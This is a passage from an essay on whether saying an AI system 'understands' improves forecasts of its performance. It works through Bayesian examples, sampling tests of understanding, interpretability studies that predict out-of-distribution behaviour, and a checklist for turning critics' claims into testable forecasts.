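If panelists who believe in machine understanding forecast no better than the rest, the reason might be that they are wrong about which systems understand. Suppose instead that an informant who is never wrong tells a forecaster that a certain system does not understand language, and she has to estimate how likely the system is to succeed at some task. Whether she should lower her estimate depends on what the informant means by "understand".

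If the informant means inner understanding, learning that a system lacks it would not by itself help predict performance, because a system could lack it and still perform perfectly, as Searle assumed in the Chinese Room. Learning that a system lacks functional understanding would be a reason to expect failure, because functional understanding largely consists in being able to do the kind of task being forecast. But in real life there is no informant, and a forecaster would have to test the system on that kind of task to find out whether it has functional understanding.

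A critic who says that a system doesn't understand therefore can't use that claim to predict failures if they mean understanding in the inner sense, and needs the tests to establish the claim if they mean it in the functional sense.

### The dilemma in numbers

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a result should change the odds that a system understands:

odds after = odds before × P(result | understands) / P(result | does not understand).

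The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose that systems with and without inner understanding would each succeed at a task 60% of the time. The ratio is then 0.6/0.6 = 1, so a success doesn't change the odds that a system has inner understanding. Hearing from the informant whether the system has it shouldn't change the forecaster's estimate of a 60% chance of success either.

For functional understanding, suppose that systems that understand a subject pass 80% of the tests on it and other systems pass 20%. If the forecaster thinks it equally likely that the system understands or doesn't, she should give it a 50% chance of passing the next test. The informant could move her to 80% or 20%, which would be very useful. But she can also give the system a test herself. If it passes, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the odds go from 1:1 to 4:1 and the probability that it understands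 rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If it keeps passing, the informant has less and less to add:

| Tests passed in a row | Probability that it understands | Chance of passing the next test | Chance if the informant says it understands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Saying that a system "understands" adds nothing to a forecast if the label only summarises results the forecaster already has. Suppose an examiner says that a system "understands" arithmetic whenever it passes at least eight tests out of ten. A forecaster who has seen all ten results learns nothing more from the label, which leaves out the exact score and which tests the system failed.

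The example assumes that a system has the same chance of passing every test, but real systems are far more uneven. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games but overlooked a simple fault in its own experiment. Passing one kind of test may therefore be weak evidence that a system will pass another kind, which is also a reason to want more than a single yes or no from the informant.

### Testing for understanding by sampling

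Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, accept that understanding is a matter of performance and define it precisely enough to test. They start with a range of questions about a subject and a way to draw questions from it at random. A person or machine understands the subject if its average score is high enough, such as 0.7 out of 1, and it almost never gives a ridiculous answer. "I don't know" can be a ridiculous answer to 1 + 1 but an excellent one to a famous open problem. In 2024 they concluded that, by this standard, language models understood only very narrow subjects, such as the capitals of countries.

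If a system gives a ridiculous answer to one question in a thousand, a tester must ask about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest also asking for explanations, since someone who correctly explains how to carry a digit has in effect answered many sums that the tester didn't ask. That inference is reasonable for people but riskier for language models, which in the "Potemkin" experiments often failed to apply concepts they had correctly defined.

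Random sampling also supports conclusions only about questions drawn in the same way. Forecasters often want to know what will happen when the questions change, and past scores can mislead them about that.

### Models with equal scores and different rules

Leyton-Brown and Shoham hold that examining a system's internal state adds nothing useful to examining its answers. An experiment by Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, is good evidence against this. They trained 270 small transformers to sort strings of brackets into two classes. In the training data, every string either was properly nested, like (()), or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model could therefore classify every string correctly by checking the nesting or just by counting the brackets. All 270 models scored at least 99% on new strings of the same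 kind.

The researchers then gave the models strings like ))((, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. Some models rejected these strings and others accepted them. A few judged them by the first bracket alone, a shortcut they did not rely on for familiar strings. No one could have predicted these differences from the models' earlier scores.

The models' internal activity on familiar strings did help predict how they would handle unfamiliar ones. A transformer has components called attention heads, which control how much each token contributes to the processing of another. On familiar strings, a head in some models gave distinctly more or less weight to the places where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones. Models with such a head usually applied the nesting rule to the unfamiliar strings. Some of these heads worked against the rule even though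 they predicted it, so a forecaster could use them to predict that a model would follow the rule without knowing how it did so.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), Huang, Tao and colleagues predicted which individual answers of a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, would be right. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price was between two limits. Researchers had already found the internal activity that the model uses to compare the price with the limits. Huang and colleagues copied this activity from a new question into the model's processing of an old question that it had answered correctly. If the model then gave the same answer it had given to the new question, it was probably using its usual method on both, so they predicted that it had answered the new question correctly.

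They measured how often a method ranked a correct answer above a wrong one, where 0.5 means guessing. When they changed the currency from dollars to lira, their method scored 0.86, compared with 0.63 for the model's own confidence. Their method did best on eight of the ten kinds of changed question. But on ordinary exam questions from many subjects, where researchers know much less about the mechanism, it scored 0.785, compared with 0.810 for confidence.

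*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls accurate prediction in new situations "arguably impossible" without understanding a model's internals. That is too strong for average performance, which forecasters have sometimes predicted well by extending trends. The methods for understanding internals also need much improvement. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says that detecting failures of generalization is still a significant challenge.

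Knowing how a system works can improve a forecast beyond what past scores allow. But the forecaster only needs to know which rule the system follows, not whether following it amounts to real understanding. If she has thought of the right variation, she can often test it directly, as Li and colleagues did with misordered brackets. Looking inside the system helps most when nobody has thought of the variation or when a test would be too dangerous or expensive.

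Knowing that a current system understands cannot directly improve forecasts about systems that nobody has built yet, and most of the disputed forecasts were about such systems. Forecasters need to identify a cause of failure that is likely to persist in later systems. Two candidates are the training objective, which *Embers of Autoregression* used to predict which ciphers would be hard, and the lack of an easy way to check answers.

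### Whether inner understanding could still be a clue

Inner and functional understanding may be correlated, even if neither guarantees the other. In people they usually go together. Suppose that half of all systems have inner understanding, and that 70% of those also have functional understanding, compared with 30% of the rest. With the same pass rates as before, learning that a system lacks inner understanding would lower its chance of passing the next test from 0.50 to

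0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38.

This is a fair objection to the first half of the dilemma, because a lack of inner understanding now predicts something. But nobody knows the real percentages for machines, since there is no accepted way to detect their inner understanding apart from their performance. The correlation in people may not carry over to systems built and trained differently. And if inner understanding matters only because it tends to come with functional understanding, knowing whether a system has it adds almost nothing to the forecast after a few tests. After three passes, the chance of passing a fourth would be 0.78 for a system known to lack inner understanding, compared with 0.79 for one whose inner understanding is unknown.

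A critic could also argue that consciousness has a function of its own. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, point out that philosophical zombies are impossible if experience has a function that nothing else could perform. On global workspace theory, for example, a mental state is conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. A system without anything like this might have trouble combining what it knows, and its lack of consciousness would then be a reason to expect failure. But the forecast would rest on the missing function, which researchers could look for directly and engineers might find another way to supply.

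### What different accounts of understanding predict

Several writers have proposed notions of understanding that avoid asking whether a system "really" understands. These notions differ a good deal in what a forecaster could predict from them.

Mitchell and Krakauer say that human understanding is based on concepts, by which they mean mental models that capture causes and compress many cases into a few principles. Their example is the progress from Ptolemy's epicycles to Kepler's ellipses to Newton's account of gravity. They leave open whether enormous systems of statistical correlations could produce equivalent abilities, and suggest that AI may have a new mode of understanding suited to different problems. They expect large statistical models to do best on problems that require a lot of recorded knowledge, and people on problems where knowledge is limited and causes are clear.

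This forecast is usable, but its record is mixed. The network that predicted planets' orbits without finding the law of gravity fits it well, but the ARC puzzles do not, because systems now solve most of them from only a few examples each. A defender could reply that some contest entries were first trained on large numbers of artificial puzzles. But if developers can make knowledge plentiful this way, a forecaster can't assume that people will keep their advantage on a problem.

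Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, read three tiers of understanding from a model's internals:

- Conceptual understanding means having an internal feature that connects different descriptions of the same thing. Claude 3 Sonnet had one for the Golden Gate Bridge that responded to mentions in several languages and to pictures. When researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model said that it was the bridge.
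- State-of-the-world understanding means connecting such features into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, or keeping track of a changing situation, as the Othello network did.
- Principled understanding means having a compact procedure that covers many facts.

The best example of the third tier, and a real case of the difference between LOOK-UP and EQUATION, is a small transformer that learned to add on a clock with 113 hours. On this clock, 55 + 71 = 126 comes out as 13. At first the model memorised the sums in its training data and failed on others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it got nearly all the unseen sums right too. Researchers found that it had learned to treat each number as a rotation and add the rotations. Someone who knew this could have predicted success on all 113² = 12,769 possible sums. A perfect score on the training sums would not have been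 enough to predict this, because the model could have had that score and still failed on the rest.

Large models are harder to predict in this way because they use what Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix" of mechanisms at once. They cite research that found a circuit for judging whether a syllogism is valid, but also other mechanisms that respond to whether its content is plausible and can outweigh the circuit. A model is less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "vegetations" and "institutions" than one about apples being fruit. Finding the circuit shows that the model has a way to get the right answer, but not that it will use it. A forecaster who also knows about the competing mechanisms can predict errors on valid arguments that sound absurd and, presumably, on invalid ones that sound sensible.

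Beckmann and Queloz also separate "crystallized" understanding, which a model acquires in training, from "fluid" understanding, the ability to find a new principle while solving a problem. They cite the ARC puzzles as evidence that language models have trouble with fluid understanding. Systems have since become much better at those puzzles, partly by proposing rules and testing them. Knowing which circuits a model formed in training may therefore be of little help in predicting what it can work out with enough time and a way to check its ideas.

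van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, take a pragmatic view. When we see someone running towards a bus stop, we assume that they want to catch the bus and predict that they will wave to the driver. We can't observe the desire itself, and we attribute it because doing so helps us predict what people do. In their view, it can be reasonable to talk about language models in the same way. A user who thinks "it has confused the two Johns" can predict the next mistake and knows what to clarify. For a vehicle landing on Mars, physics works better.

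By this standard, saying that a model understands something is justified only as far as the predictions based on it come true. The experiments on how people judge AI suggest caution, because people expected ChatGPT to struggle with the problems that people find hard, and it did not. The pragmatic view may work well for predicting the next turn of a conversation, where the user can quickly correct a wrong guess, but much worse for predicting what a model will do on a different kind of task.

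Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, argue that many critics treat understanding as one thing when it is several. Someone who understands the instruction to do a backflip might be able to write about backflips, recognise one or perform one. If a person carrying heavy boxes calls out "door!", a listener might know the word and still not realise that it is a request. Separating these abilities is enough to prevent some bad forecasts, such as expecting a text-only model to write badly about gymnastics because it cannot perform a backflip.

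Sahlgren and Carlsson add that if "real" understanding makes no difference to behaviour, people who build language systems need not be concerned with it. They challenge critics to name something that nobody can do with language without such understanding. That is a good question, but a critic's failure to answer it would not tell a forecaster when machines will succeed. They also say that a failure shows only what current models cannot do. This is usually true, but a forecaster who applied it to every failure would never predict a limit.

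### Turning the claim into a forecast

To get a forecast from "it does not really understand", a critic has to add a task, a variation that should cause trouble, a threshold for failure, a date and a mechanism. The critics in this debate have usually left some of these out. Bar-Hillel named a sentence and explained why machines would mistranslate it, but gave no date. Vitor agreed to prompts, a pass mark and a deadline for his bet about pictures, but the phrase "no world model" left open which details a generator would get wrong. The mechanism matters because it connects the missing understanding to the task and lets others check whether a system failed for the reason the critic gave.

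Chen and colleagues offer a similar checklist for claims about what a system understands. It covers which system and subject the claim is about, what kind of understanding the speaker means, and whether the evidence fits that kind. A forecast also needs the threshold and the date.

Their own paper contains a claim to try this on. They write that AI systems regularly fail in ways that suggest a "critical gap" between matching surface patterns and deeper understanding, and they mention errors in healthcare. They do not present this as a forecast. One of their examples, a chatbot that may or may not understand anxiety, could provide one:

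- **Task:** The best chatbot available to the public reads a patient's message and says whether the patient should be assessed for an anxiety disorder. A panel of clinicians who have interviewed the patients provides the correct answers.
- **Variation:** Half of the messages use the expected words, such as "panic attack". In the other half, the words are misleading. Some patients describe symptoms without naming them, for instance by saying that they now take the stairs because the lift doors close. Others have no disorder but write that they are "anxious to get started" in a new job.
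- **Threshold:** The chatbot's accuracy falls by at least 10 percentage points more than that of other clinicians reading the same messages.
- **Date:** 31 December 2027, using messages written after the chatbot's training ended.
- **Mechanism:** The chatbot relies on words that often accompany a diagnosis. It should therefore miss patients who don't use them and raise false alarms about healthy people who do.

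With 400 messages in each half and accuracy of around 90%, chance alone would typically make the two halves differ by about 3 percentage points, so a difference of 10 would be hard to attribute to chance. The critic then states a probability, preferably after trying a few dozen messages on a current chatbot.

If the chatbot's accuracy falls by 15 points more than the clinicians' but its errors are unrelated to the misleading words, the critic predicted the failure correctly but was wrong about its cause. The critic's explanation would then be a poor basis for predicting how the chatbot will do with depression. If the chatbot's accuracy falls no more than the clinicians', the critic can still say that it does not know what anxiety feels like, but should stop citing that as a reason to expect it to miss anxious patients.
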